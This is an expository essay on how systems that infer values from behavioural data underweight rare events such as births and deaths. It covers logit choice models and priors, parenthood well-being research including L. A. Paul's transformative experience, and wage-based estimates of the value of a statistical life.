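# Frequency versus significance: why behavioural data underweights rare life-defining events

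## Why routine choices say little about how much rare events matter

Behavioural data are records of what people did: their purchases, clicks, job choices, messages and ratings. Economists, psychologists and software engineers use them to infer what people care about, because choosing one available option over another is some evidence of preferring it. Nearly all of these records concern routine matters. A family buys food every week but decides perhaps once or twice where a dying parent should spend his last months. Births, deaths, crises and moral emergencies leave few records, yet one of them can matter more to a person than years of shopping. This raises the question of whether a system that learns human values from behavioural data misjudges the weight of rare events, and if so, in which direction and why.

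A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's actual choices. A stated preference is what the person reports when asked, usually about a hypothetical choice. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out that nobody can observe either kind directly. Research on attitudes to risk uses both. According to *How people know their risk preference*, economists have commonly studied real saving and consumption or choices between lotteries, while personality and clinical psychologists have asked people how willing they are to take risks.

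Neither kind necessarily matches what is good for the person. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's actual interests "normative preferences". They treat a choice as the combined result of those interests and other factors, such as analytic errors, impulses, inattention and misinformation.

A value learner is any system that estimates what people care about from data about them. An economist's regression is one, and so is the software that picks stories for a social network's users. To get from choices to values, a value learner needs an assumption about how the two are related, and a common one is the logit choice model. It assumes that people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage, but not always:

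P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

Here w is the advantage of option A over the alternative. When w is 0, the person picks at random. When w is 1, she picks A about 73% of the time, at 2 about 88%, at 5 about 99.3%, and at 8 about 99.97%.

The same rule appears in artificial intelligence research under the name softmax. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a version in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The number α sets how consistent the agent is. At 0 the agent acts at random, and in the limit of large α it always takes the best action. With two options this reduces to the logit formula, with w equal to α times the difference in utility. A weight of 8 therefore means that one option's advantage is large compared with the person's ordinary inconsistency. If panic makes someone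 more erratic in an emergency than in a shop, the same concern will produce a smaller w in the emergency.

### Significance and total importance

Here, significance means how much one occurrence of an event matters to the person concerned, regardless of how often it happens. Total importance is significance multiplied by frequency, so a common event can have less significance than a rare one but more total importance.

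Psychologists have measured something close to significance for decades. The Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which Holmes and Rahe published in 1967, weights 43 life events by how much readjustment people judged each to demand compared with marriage. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The social readjustment rating scale*, collected new ratings from 540 adults, most of them in the United Kingdom, with marriage fixed at 50. The death of a spouse or life partner averaged 86.8, a minor violation of the law 22.1 and Christmas 19.8. The 1967 weights for the same three were 100, 11 and 12. Losing a spouse was therefore rated as demanding about eight times as much readjustment as Christmas in 1967, but only a little over four times as much in the new ratings. Part of that drop may be because the new scale stopped at 100, so nobody could rate an event at more than twice marriage.

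Readjustment is also a poor measure of value. In the new ratings, pregnancy scores 64.7 and a major injury or illness 64.4, but few people would call them equally good or bad. The scale supports the modest claim that people see large differences between individual events and roughly agree on their order.

How rare heavy events are depends on how broadly one defines them. In *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events*, Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2026) analysed yearly reports from two long-running household surveys, one Swiss and one Australian. No adverse event occurred in more than half of the person-years. The death of a spouse or child was among the three least common events in the Australian survey, along with natural disasters and jail. But the two most common events in both countries were the illness or injury of someone close and the death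 of someone close, which together made up 54% of the Swiss events and 41% of the Australian ones. Small troubles are far more frequent than any of these. *Repeated Online Surveillance of Stress and Stress Management Effectiveness in Australian Adults*, a pilot survey of 115 adults, found daily hassles in about 70% of the fortnightly reports and major life events in fewer than 10%.

There is evidence that frequent small events can outweigh rare large ones in total. *Comparison of two modes of stress measurement* (1981) used a checklist of daily hassles that middle-aged adults completed once a month for ten months. The hassles predicted both current and later psychological symptoms better than scores for major life events did. In *The LIVES Daily Hassles Scale and Its Relation to Life Satisfaction* (2021), Udayar, Urbanaviciute and colleagues cautiously conclude that major events may have a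 smaller cumulative effect than minor recurring ones. Two problems weaken the comparison. Hassles scales can overlap with the distress they are supposed to predict, as Udayar and colleagues discuss. A large event can also cause small ones. In the Australian panel, people who lost a job in a given year had about twelve times the odds of a major worsening in their finances that year, and months of money worries would then count as hassles.

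Still, a value learner may well be right to attribute most of a person's total concern to routine matters. The error at issue is only in the weight it gives a rare event when that event is at stake.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example and the next part are illustrative arithmetic, and no data set lies behind them.

Suppose a value learner has a record of one person's choices, each of which, for simplicity, involves only one consideration. In 10,000 of them, one option is better on a routine consideration, such as convenience, whose true weight is 1. In 3 others, one option is better on an emergency consideration, such as keeping a child out of danger, whose true weight is 8. The person took the protective option all three times, which has a probability of 0.999 at that weight. Convenience has far more total importance across the record, at 10,000 × 1 against 3 × 8.

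The learner also uses regularisation, a penalty or prior that pulls estimates towards a default, usually zero, when data are scarce. Here the prior on each weight is a standard normal distribution, so before any data arrive, the most likely value is 0, about two-thirds of the probability lies between −1 and 1, and almost none lies beyond 4.

For the emergency weight, the learner looks for the w that makes the following sum as large as possible, where P(w) is the logit probability of a protective choice and n is the number of such choices:

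n × ln P(w) − w²/2

The first term rewards values of w that make the observed choices likely. The second penalises values far from zero. At the best value the two pulls balance, which gives

n(1 − P(w)) = w

With n = 3, the solution is w ≈ 0.88. At that value, the model predicts a protective choice 70.7% of the time, and the remaining 29.3% multiplied by 3 is 0.88, which equals w.

The prior hardly affects the estimated weight of convenience. At a true weight of 1, about 7,311 of the 10,000 choices should go to the more convenient option, giving an estimate of 0.9995. The learner therefore estimates weights of roughly 1.0 for convenience and 0.88 for the child's safety, when the true weights are 1 and 8.

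The learner predicts badly when the two considerations conflict. Given a choice between a convenient option and a protective one, the real person would choose the protective option 99.9% of the time, because its net advantage is 7. The learner estimates this advantage at −0.12 and predicts that the person would choose the protective option 47% of the time. An assistant acting on these estimates would pick the convenient option.

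The low estimate depends on the prior as well as on the scarcity of data. Without the prior, every increase in w makes the three unanimous choices slightly more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this separation, which occurs when some combination of the inputs predicts the outcome perfectly. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) credits Albert and Anderson with the 1984 result that the ordinary maximum likelihood estimates are then infinite. The three choices suggest that the emergency weight is probably positive and could be very large, but regularisation turns that uncertainty into a definite low number. The weight is only "probably" positive because someone who did not care about emergencies at all would still make the same three choices one time in eight.

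The emergency estimate in the example is low because the standard normal prior all but rules out a weight of 8 from the start. But a learner needs some prior or penalty to get a finite answer, and defaults that statisticians recommend for general use also favour small weights. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, observe that actual effects tend to be limited in size. They consider a typical effect unlikely to be as large as 5 on the logit scale, which would move a probability from 0.50 to 0.99. They recommend a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal. Using this prior in the example raises the emergency estimate from 0.88 to 1.91.

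They found that fat-tailed Cauchy priors predicted better than normal ones on a collection of data sets, and they suspect this is because real coefficients include many small values and occasional large ones. That pattern fits the present problem rather well, but 1.91 is still far from 8. In the simplest case, their prior works almost like adding half a success and half a failure to the data. Three protective choices then become 3.5 against 0.5, or odds of 7 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.95, close to 1.91.

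Dropping predictors until the software gives a stable answer is a cruder way to deal with separation, and it does more harm. Gelman and colleagues, citing the political scientist Christopher Zorn, report that analysts often do this and that it typically removes the strongest predictors. In the example, the analyst would drop the child's safety as a predictor and keep convenience.

### Saturation, and counting the rare choices more often

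A second difficulty would remain even with an ideal prior. The logit curve flattens at the top, so once a consideration is strong enough to settle nearly every choice, making it stronger barely changes what the person does. The probability of three unanimous choices is 0.999 if the weight is 8 and 0.683 if it is 2. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5 for a weight of 8 over 2, and about 1.05 for 8 over 4.

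Fisher information measures how much one choice reveals about a weight. In the logit model it is P(1 − P), which is 0.197 at weight 1 and 0.000335 at weight 8. It is lower at weight 8 because the person cares so much about the outcome that she chooses the same way almost every time, so her choices reveal little about the exact weight. One emergency choice therefore gives about 1/590 as much information about its weight as a routine choice gives about its own, and the record contains only 3 emergency choices, compared with 10,000 routine ones.

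One possible remedy is importance weighting, which counts some observations more than others when fitting a model. The learner could count each emergency choice 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The table gives the resulting estimates of the emergency weight under the standard normal prior and under the Cauchy prior of Gelman and colleagues. The true weight is still 8.

| Count for each emergency choice | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
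|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 4.24 | 7.09 |
| 1,000 | 6.18 | 9.64 |

The estimates rise in every row without converging. Even a multiplier of 1,000 gives an estimate below the true value with the normal prior, but the same multiplier gives one above it with the Cauchy prior. The person's three choices are the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's settings.

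Counting the choices k times changes the balance to kn(1 − P(w)) = w. This is the same equation as n(1 − P(w)) = w/k, which comes from a normal prior with k times the variance. Multiplying the data by 100 is therefore equivalent to making the prior ten times as wide. Importance weighting can undo shrinkage, but someone has to choose the multiplier, and choosing it well requires knowing roughly how much the emergency matters, which is the quantity being estimated.

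Records of additional real emergencies help more than copies of existing records. Suppose the learner pools the records of 1,000 similar people with three emergencies each. At weight 8, about one choice in 2,980 goes against protection, so the 3,000 pooled choices should include about one exception. With exactly one, the estimate without a prior is the logarithm of 2,999, or 8.0, which is nearly exact. With the standard normal prior, it is still only 6.05. But more than a third of such pools would contain no exceptions, and the estimate without a prior would again be infinite. Recording errors lower the estimate. If 1% of the emergency entries have the outcome reversed, a learner that doesn't allow for errors will settle near 4.6 however many records it has, because it treats the errors as evidence that people sometimes do not care.

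Pooling also gives a group average, even though the question may be about one person. Some people are more prone to emergencies than others. In both panels that Evers and colleagues studied, differences between individuals and between households predicted adverse events more strongly than other events in the same or the previous year did. A pool of crisis decisions will therefore over-represent people who have many crises, and their priorities may differ from everyone else's.

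### Where the weight can go wrong

A value learner can misjudge a rare event because the event is missing from its data, because its fitting method shrinks the event's weight, or because the person's behaviour doesn't accurately reflect what they care about. The eight cases below test these faults separately where possible, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

When the event is missing, the learner in the example has n = 0. Its best estimate of the emergency weight is then zero, the centre of the prior, and a multiplier of 1,000 does not change it. Many different sets of values would fit the remaining choices equally well. Data from another source helps, either stated preferences or curated data, meaning examples that people collect or write specifically to cover cases that ordinary records lack.

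When the fault lies in the fitting, there is some evidence but not much, and a wider prior, more emergencies in the data or a well-chosen multiplier can each raise the estimate. Of the three faults, only this one biases the estimate in a predictable direction, at least in simple models like the one here. A prior centred on zero pulls estimates towards zero, most strongly where data are scarce.

Misleading behaviour can push the estimate either way, and more data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict his next cigarette very well and still fail to identify what he values. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of US smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried during the previous year, stopping for at least a day before relapsing.

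People seem to recognise that someone's most frequent choice may not be the one they value most. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people a map on which a character went out to eat three times. The character ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. Although the character ate donuts more often, 54% of people said it preferred the café. A computer model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

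The result is weaker than the word "majority" suggests. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which already includes an even split, and the textbook formula for 50 people gives about 14. The experiment does not establish that people infer a preference for the café, but it is evidence against the idea that they simply count choices, since counting would have produced a clear majority for donuts. The paper reports "little support" for treating what someone chooses most often as what she values most. However, the choice was about lunch, and the subjects were judging a drawn character whose true preferences nobody could check.

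Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which they expect people's choices to diverge from their interests: passive choice, complexity, marketing, choices between the present and the future, and limited personal experience, which is the most relevant to rare events. People often learn what suits them by making mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time a holder pays a fee, she becomes a third less likely to pay it the next month. Beshears and colleagues therefore advise economists to give more weight to choices that people make after long experience. Routine choices can meet that standard, but a person who decides once whether to put a parent on a ventilator has no later, better-informed choices for economists to observe. Some experiments also suggest that people who learn only from experience give rare outcomes too little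 weight.

People may also make large one-off decisions passively, by accepting the default. At four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans, 25% to 43% of employees had joined after six months when they had to opt in, and 86% to 96% when they had to opt out. These records mostly reflect the employer's choice of default rather than what employees wanted for their old age. An observer could infer indifference to retirement from the opt-in records and strong concern from the opt-out records.

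Asking people directly avoids some of this. Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports deserve some weight but should not be taken at face value. They also note that researchers can ask about a choice in any context, without waiting for it to arise. That makes stated preferences the natural source of evidence on emergencies that most people have not yet faced, though most respondents will be judging something they have never experienced.

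## Births: what daily diaries and life evaluations say about parenthood

Parenthood is a good test of the premise that rare events carry unusual weight, because a first birth happens at most once in a person's life, yet many people have been through one and researchers have asked them about it in several ways. Parents rate their children very highly when the question is general. The Washington Times (2004) reported the psychologist Norbert Schwarz as saying that women in conventional surveys typically insist that being with their children is their greatest joy. Parents answer less positively when the questions are more detailed.

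### The day reconstruction method

In experience sampling, researchers prompt people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. This avoids errors of memory, but it is expensive, burdens participants and seldom catches uncommon or brief events. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, giving each a short name and rough start and end times. For each episode in turn, they then note what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate 12 feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Reliving the day in order should make them report how they felt that evening, for example, rather than their general opinion of evenings.

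They tried the method on 1,018 employed women in Texas and analysed the 909 who had worked the day before. The average diary had 14.1 episodes of about an hour each. In the table, positive feeling is the average of "happy", "warm/friendly" and "enjoying myself", and negative feeling is the average of six ratings, including frustration and worry.

| Activity | Positive feeling | Negative feeling | Hours per day, all women | Women reporting it |
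|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Socializing | 4.59 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 65% |
| Watching TV | 4.19 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Shopping | 3.95 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Taking care of my children | 3.86 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 36% |
| Housework | 3.73 | 0.77 | 1.1 | 49% |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 87% |

Childcare ranked 12th of the 16 activities for positive feeling, but those ranked 8th to 13th were nearly tied, with scores between 3.95 and 3.81. The average over all the women's time was 3.89, so an hour of childcare was about as pleasant as the average hour. A post on Econlib (2008) objects to the popular reading of the ranking, that women enjoy almost everything more than looking after their children. Childcare did have the second-highest negative score, after work, and the women were more tired during it than during anything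 except naps.

Everyone in the Texas sample had already done a day's work, which may partly explain why childcare ranked low. The American Time Use Survey samples the whole population. *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender* explains that the 2010 survey asked about feelings during three randomly chosen activities from the previous day. Parents in the survey report more happiness and meaning during childcare than during paid work, housework or leisure, so the low rank in Texas may reflect the sample more than parenthood.

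### What a learner would make of the diaries

The diaries also record how people spent their time, which is the closest they come to recording revealed preferences. A value learner that counted hours would rank work first and intimate relations joint last, although intimate relations scored highest for positive feeling. Bosworth and colleagues (2024), in *Parental time investments and instantaneous well-being in the United States*, found a similar conflict among American mothers. Those with more education spend more time on childcare but report less happiness while doing it. They therefore seem to value childcare more than other mothers do if judged by their hours, but less if judged by their happiness.

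The learner could instead multiply hours by feeling and add up the day. Only 36% of the women reported any childcare, so the sample average of 1.1 hours means about three hours for each woman who did. If those hours replaced typical ones, the child would lower her daily total of about 56 points by about 0.1. If they replaced television, the total would fall by about 1 point, and if they replaced paid work, it would rise by about 0.7. The learner would conclude that having a child makes very little difference, and that whether it raises or lowers the total depends on what the mother would otherwise have been doing.

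This sum leaves out feelings about a child that arise during other activities. If a mother worries about her sick child while at work, the diary counts the worry under work. The sum also compares activities within one life, when the question is how that life compares with one without the child. Newer studies survey parents on more days or more often each day. *Personality moderates associations between personal time and parental well-being* is based on eight daily surveys of parents, and *I got all sorts of solitude, but that solitude wasn't mine* is based on five short surveys of mothers a day. These surveys describe family life in more detail, but they still don't compare it with life without the child.

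A one-day diary will almost never cover the day of a birth. *Charting the internal landscape* notes more generally that such diaries miss infrequent activities that may still be important to well-being. The study uses a variant, the event reconstruction method, in which participants describe their most recent episode of each activity, however long ago it was. This provides more records of rare episodes, but the researcher still has to decide how much each one should count.

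### Pleasure and reward

White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, argue that the diary method neglects what people think about their activities, so they added questions about thoughts to the diary. According to Jarrett (2009), in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*, 625 people divided the previous day into about ten episodes each. They rated their feelings during each episode, along with thoughts such as whether the activity was worthwhile or meaningful. Each activity received a pleasure score based on the feelings and a reward score based on the thoughts.

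Time with children ranked around the middle of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television and outdoor activities. Work ranked first for reward, and time with children was not far behind. Commuting ranked low on both.

A learner that used the reward scores would therefore value time with children highly, but time at work even more. Both activities are routine, so this doesn't show that rare events outweigh routine ones. A birth is rare, but most of what follows from it happens every day, so daily records do cover part of what makes it significant. They may still miss its significance because they measure pleasure, which is a different problem from having too few observations.

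### Ratings of life as a whole, and adaptation

Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, which in principle covers everything a child changes. Parents are not clearly more satisfied than people without children. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul reports that many measures show lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, and that people who never had children are about as satisfied as those whose children have left. Parents' highs seem to be higher and their lows lower, which an average conceals. One study she cites found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers.

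Parents may differ from other adults in ways besides having children, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, give a better estimate of the effect of having a child. *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* reports that in one such study, happiness rose around the birth of a first child and then returned to its earlier level. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had a child between 2018 and 2019 with demographically matched people who did not, and found no consistent difference in life satisfaction or meaning in life.

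The result for meaning seems at odds with White and Dolan's finding that people think of time with children as rewarding. Perhaps children take time from work and other activities that people also find rewarding, so overall meaning hardly changes. A year may also be too short for a change to appear. An overall score can also hide changes that cancel out, which is why Aassve, Luppi and Mencarini (2021), in *A first glance into the black box of life satisfaction surrounding childbearing*, split life satisfaction into 17 domains.

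Psychologists call the return to an earlier level adaptation. In its strong form, the theory holds that everyone inevitably returns to a set point of happiness after any major event. The evidence does not support that for all events. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which the loss of a spouse, divorce and unemployment caused sustained declines in well-being, while marriage and childbirth brought gains that did not last. *Predicting wellbeing over one year*, by contrast, cites meta-analytic evidence that having children can have lasting effects and that people vary a great deal. Both can be true, since the average gain may fade while some parents stay happier than before and others stay less happy.

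Unemployment is the best-supported exception to adaptation. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who found complete adaptation to marriage but incomplete adaptation to unemployment and severe disability, even after many years. The evidence on bereavement is less consistent. The quality-of-life summary cites one study that found no long-term effect of widowhood and an earlier one that found an effect two years after the death. Even job loss made no consistent difference in the matched comparison of 2018 and 2019. Still, the evidence of lasting change in well-being is clearer for some losses than for births.

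### Do people overstate how much events matter?

Adaptation complicates attempts to correct behavioural data by asking people what matters to them. If a person expects an event to transform her happiness and it doesn't, she overestimated its effect. Kahneman and colleagues' focusing hypothesis could explain such errors. They propose that people think about a circumstance when they evaluate it, but in ordinary life their attention is mostly elsewhere. A question about life satisfaction, for example, reminds people that they are rich or divorced.

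Their data fit this. Household income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with the balance of positive and negative feeling during the day. Married women were slightly more satisfied with their lives than divorced women, but the divorced women felt slightly better during the day. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because the women were not predicting anything. The same mechanism should still affect forecasts, since someone who imagines life after a divorce thinks about the divorce and leaves out everyday activities such as commuting and watching television.

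Memory and general beliefs can also mislead. Kahneman and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which people gave general ratings of activities and rated time with their children the most enjoyable. They suggest that people answering such questions think of model examples of an activity rather than typical ones, and are reluctant to give answers that would sound improper. For example, a mother who says that she enjoys her kids may also say that they were a pain last night.

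A learner that replaced scarce behavioural data with statements of this kind could go from underestimating rare events to overestimating them. But these would be overestimates only if an event's significance were its effect on feelings, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A widow whose life satisfaction has recovered after five years still cares that her husband died. A father whose mood is the same as before his daughter's birth may still be willing to give up his house to save her life, so we can't infer from his mood how much he cares about her.

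The novelist Zadie Smith makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*. She says her child is only occasionally a pleasure but mostly a joy, by which she means a mixture of terror, pain and delight. White and Dolan also think "I enjoy my kids" may be true if enjoyment includes reward.

This reply makes testimony harder to check. If a parent says her child matters more than anything, and her mood doesn't count as evidence either way, an observer needs another way to tell deep concern from a socially expected answer. The observer could look at what she would sacrifice for the child, or at how she would choose between whole life stories.

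### When the event changes the preferences

Paul raises a further difficulty that would remain even if researchers could measure mood and meaning perfectly. Her argument starts from the usual account of rational choice, in which a person lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value and a probability, and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Prospective parents are supposed to do something like this by imagining what having a child would be like for them.

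Paul thinks people without children cannot decide whether to become parents by calculating how good or bad it would be for them. She uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so she cannot know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul argues that someone without children is in the same position. Babysitting is too different from parenthood, and other parents' descriptions help no more than a description of Vegemite helps someone who has never tasted anything like it. Without a value for the outcome, they cannot do the calculation. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because using them also requires knowing how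 bad each outcome would be.

Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It may also be personally transformative, meaning it changes the person's core preferences. Someone might rate parenthood negatively by her current preferences and positively by those she acquires once the child arrives. Paul says there is sociological evidence that this happens. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), her answer to critics, she repeats that becoming a parent often changes people's preferences.

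The first kind of transformation causes less trouble for a value learner than the second. It is mainly a problem for the person deciding, since an outside observer can use statistics about parents without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul finds it strange to decide whether to have a child from such statistics, because survey averages could then lead someone who has always wanted a child to stay childless, or someone who dreads having one to become a parent.

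The change in preferences affects the observer just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman rates life with a child 2 points below life without one before the birth, and 4 points above it afterwards. A learner that averages all her records will estimate a negative value until a third of them come from after the birth, and a positive value after that. If the records arrive at a steady rate from age 18 and she gives birth at 30, the estimate changes sign when she turns 36, six years after her preferences changed. Her earlier choices and later statements express different preferences, and neither is mistaken, so collecting more data would not show which to use.

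### Replies to Paul

Several philosophers deny that prospective parents are so ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points to the parts of parenthood that people already know, such as lack of sleep and money. Paul answers that if Harman's earlier experience was similar enough, parenthood was not transformative for her. This answer keeps the theory intact, but the theory may then apply to fewer people than it first seemed to. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) reaffirms a view first posted in 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to have children.

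Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a person can know an outcome's value without knowing what it is like. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking in the box is obviously reasonable. Paul replies that someone who chooses this way is not choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that in such personal matters she should assign the value herself. This reply is stronger when applied to a person making her own choices than to a learner trying to estimate her values. But reports about parenthood are far more mixed than reports about the box, and Sarah Moss adds that an individual may not know which group's statistics apply to her.

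To account for changing preferences, Richard Pettigrew proposes estimating the chance of each set of future preferences from what happened to other people, then combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into one weighted total. In the example above, the number of records set the weights by accident, whereas under his proposal someone would have to choose them deliberately. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it assumes the scores of different selves share a scale. A 4 from the mother may not mean the same as a 4 from the same woman before she had a child. Pettigrew has suggested a way to match the scales, but it is still unclear whether any such comparison succeeds.

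Rachael Briggs suggests giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had on another path, without favouring her present ones. A learner could apply this to someone whose life is already on record. It is less useful to a woman who is still deciding whether to have a child, because her decision determines which preferences she will actually have later.

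## Deaths: what wages reveal about the value of avoiding a fatal risk

Researchers can't interview people about their own deaths as they can interview parents after a birth, so economists study choices that carry a small risk of death. Some jobs are slightly more dangerous than others, and if workers know this and dislike it, employers have to pay more to fill the dangerous ones. The extra pay indicates how workers trade money against a small risk of dying.

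The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the extra pay divided by the extra risk of death. Suppose one job pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar job and adds 1 in 10,000 to the worker's risk of dying that year:

VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

If 10,000 people took the more dangerous job, together they would earn $10 million more each year, and on average one more of them would die. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance page, gives an example with payments instead of wages. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million and on average one fewer of them would die.

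Workers' choices are informative because the risk is small. A job that meant certain death would reveal as little as the emergency choices in the worked example, because nearly everyone would refuse it at any wage. When the risk is 1 in 10,000, some people take the job and others don't, so economists can estimate how much extra pay workers require to accept the risk. Economists also have plenty of records, and an ordinary wage regression has no prior that pulls the estimate towards zero. The remaining question is whether the behaviour reflects what workers care about.

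### The wage regression

Economists can't observe the same worker in two jobs that differ only in their danger. They compare many workers instead, and use a regression to adjust for other differences. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the basic form:

wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error

The wage is hourly, and the fatality rate is the yearly death rate in the worker's type of job. The other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. Economists want to estimate β₁, the extra hourly pay for each unit of risk. If they measure the fatality rate in deaths per 10,000 workers and β₁ is $0.50, they multiply it by 2,000 working hours to get $1,000 a year, and then by 10,000 to get a VSL of $10 million.

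Most studies use the logarithm of the wage, which makes β₁ a proportion of pay. A coefficient of 0.02 would mean workers earn 2% more for an added risk of 1 in 10,000. At a salary of $50,000, that is again $1,000 a year and a VSL of $10 million. At twice the salary, the same coefficient gives a VSL of $20 million.

β₁ measures how workers value their safety only if they know the risks. Suppose they demand $1,000 for an added risk that they believe is 2 in 10,000 but is really 1 in 10,000. They value a statistical life at $5 million, but an economist who divides by the true risk will get $10 million. If workers overlook a danger, the economist's estimate will be too low. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, note that people are poor at evaluating small changes in mortality risk. Laboratory experiments on rare outcomes suggest that people can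 err in either direction.

Workers must also have a real choice among jobs. In Viscusi's analysis, estimates from samples of nonwhite workers are about $11 million lower than others, which implies that these workers receive little or no extra pay for fatal risks. A value learner that inferred preferences directly from their wages would conclude that they care little about avoiding those risks. Viscusi attributes the gap to employers offering them worse terms than they offer white workers. Only about 14 of his 1,025 estimates come from such samples, but he notes that the result agrees with earlier work. If he is right, wages underestimate how much these workers value their lives, and more data from the same labour market would not correct the error.

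Finally, the regression must account for every other difference between dangerous and safe jobs that affects pay. A dangerous job may also be dirty or exhausting, and if the regression attributes all of the extra pay to the risk of death, the VSL will be too high. Economists can measure one such difference, the risk of nonfatal injury, and adjusting for it lowers the estimates by about $0.4 million in Viscusi's analysis. Differences between workers can instead make the VSL too low. People with scarce skills may use their bargaining power to get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which makes the extra pay for danger look smaller than it is.

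Even a perfect wage regression would only measure the preferences of people who take dangerous jobs. They probably mind danger less than other people do, so the extra pay they accept for a fatal risk is likely to be too low for everyone else. Abdel Haq and colleagues list such unrepresentative preferences as one reason why revealed preferences are not automatically better than stated ones.

### Selective publication and bad death statistics

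Viscusi collected 1,025 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 labour market studies. Their mean is $12.0 million in 2015 dollars and their median is $9.7 million, but they range from −$1.7 million at the 5th percentile to $35.7 million at the 95th. A negative VSL would mean that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work, which few economists believe. But imprecise studies will sometimes produce negative estimates by chance, and researchers who discard these while keeping the very high ones will raise the average.

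There are signs that this happens. When Viscusi used only each study's preferred estimate, none of the 68 was negative. *The Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2022) describes another analysis by Kochi and colleagues that left out negative estimates. Restoring them lowered its central value by 24%.

To correct for selective publication, Viscusi uses the standard error of each estimate, which measures its imprecision. Suppose the true VSL is $8 million. A study with a standard error of $8 million will reach statistical significance only if its estimate happens to exceed about $16 million. If journals favour significant results, the imprecise studies that they publish will therefore tend to have high estimates. Viscusi fits a line to the relationship:

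estimate = α₀ + α₁ × standard error

The corrected VSL is α₀, the value at a standard error of zero. His results, in millions of 2015 dollars, depend heavily on which estimates he includes and what else he adjusts for.

| Estimates used | Raw mean | Corrected, no other adjustments | Corrected, preferred methods | Same, for US studies with the best death data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 | 12.0 | 0.14 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
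| One "best" estimate from each study | 12.2 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Without other adjustments, the correction gives a VSL of $0.14 million, which is hard to believe because it is little more than three years of the average pay in these studies. Imprecise estimates can also be high without being biased, because a group of workers who value safety more will tend to produce both a larger estimate and a larger standard error. After adjusting for differences in the studies' methods and samples, Viscusi gets $8.1 million from all the estimates, with a 95% confidence interval of $6.9 million to $9.2 million.

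After correction for selective publication, the authors' preferred estimates give only $3.5 million, although their raw average is almost the same as the full set's. Viscusi attributes the gap to how researchers choose their preferred estimates, and he trusts the full set more. So selective publication very probably inflates the published values, but correcting for it could lower them by anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds, depending on which set is used.

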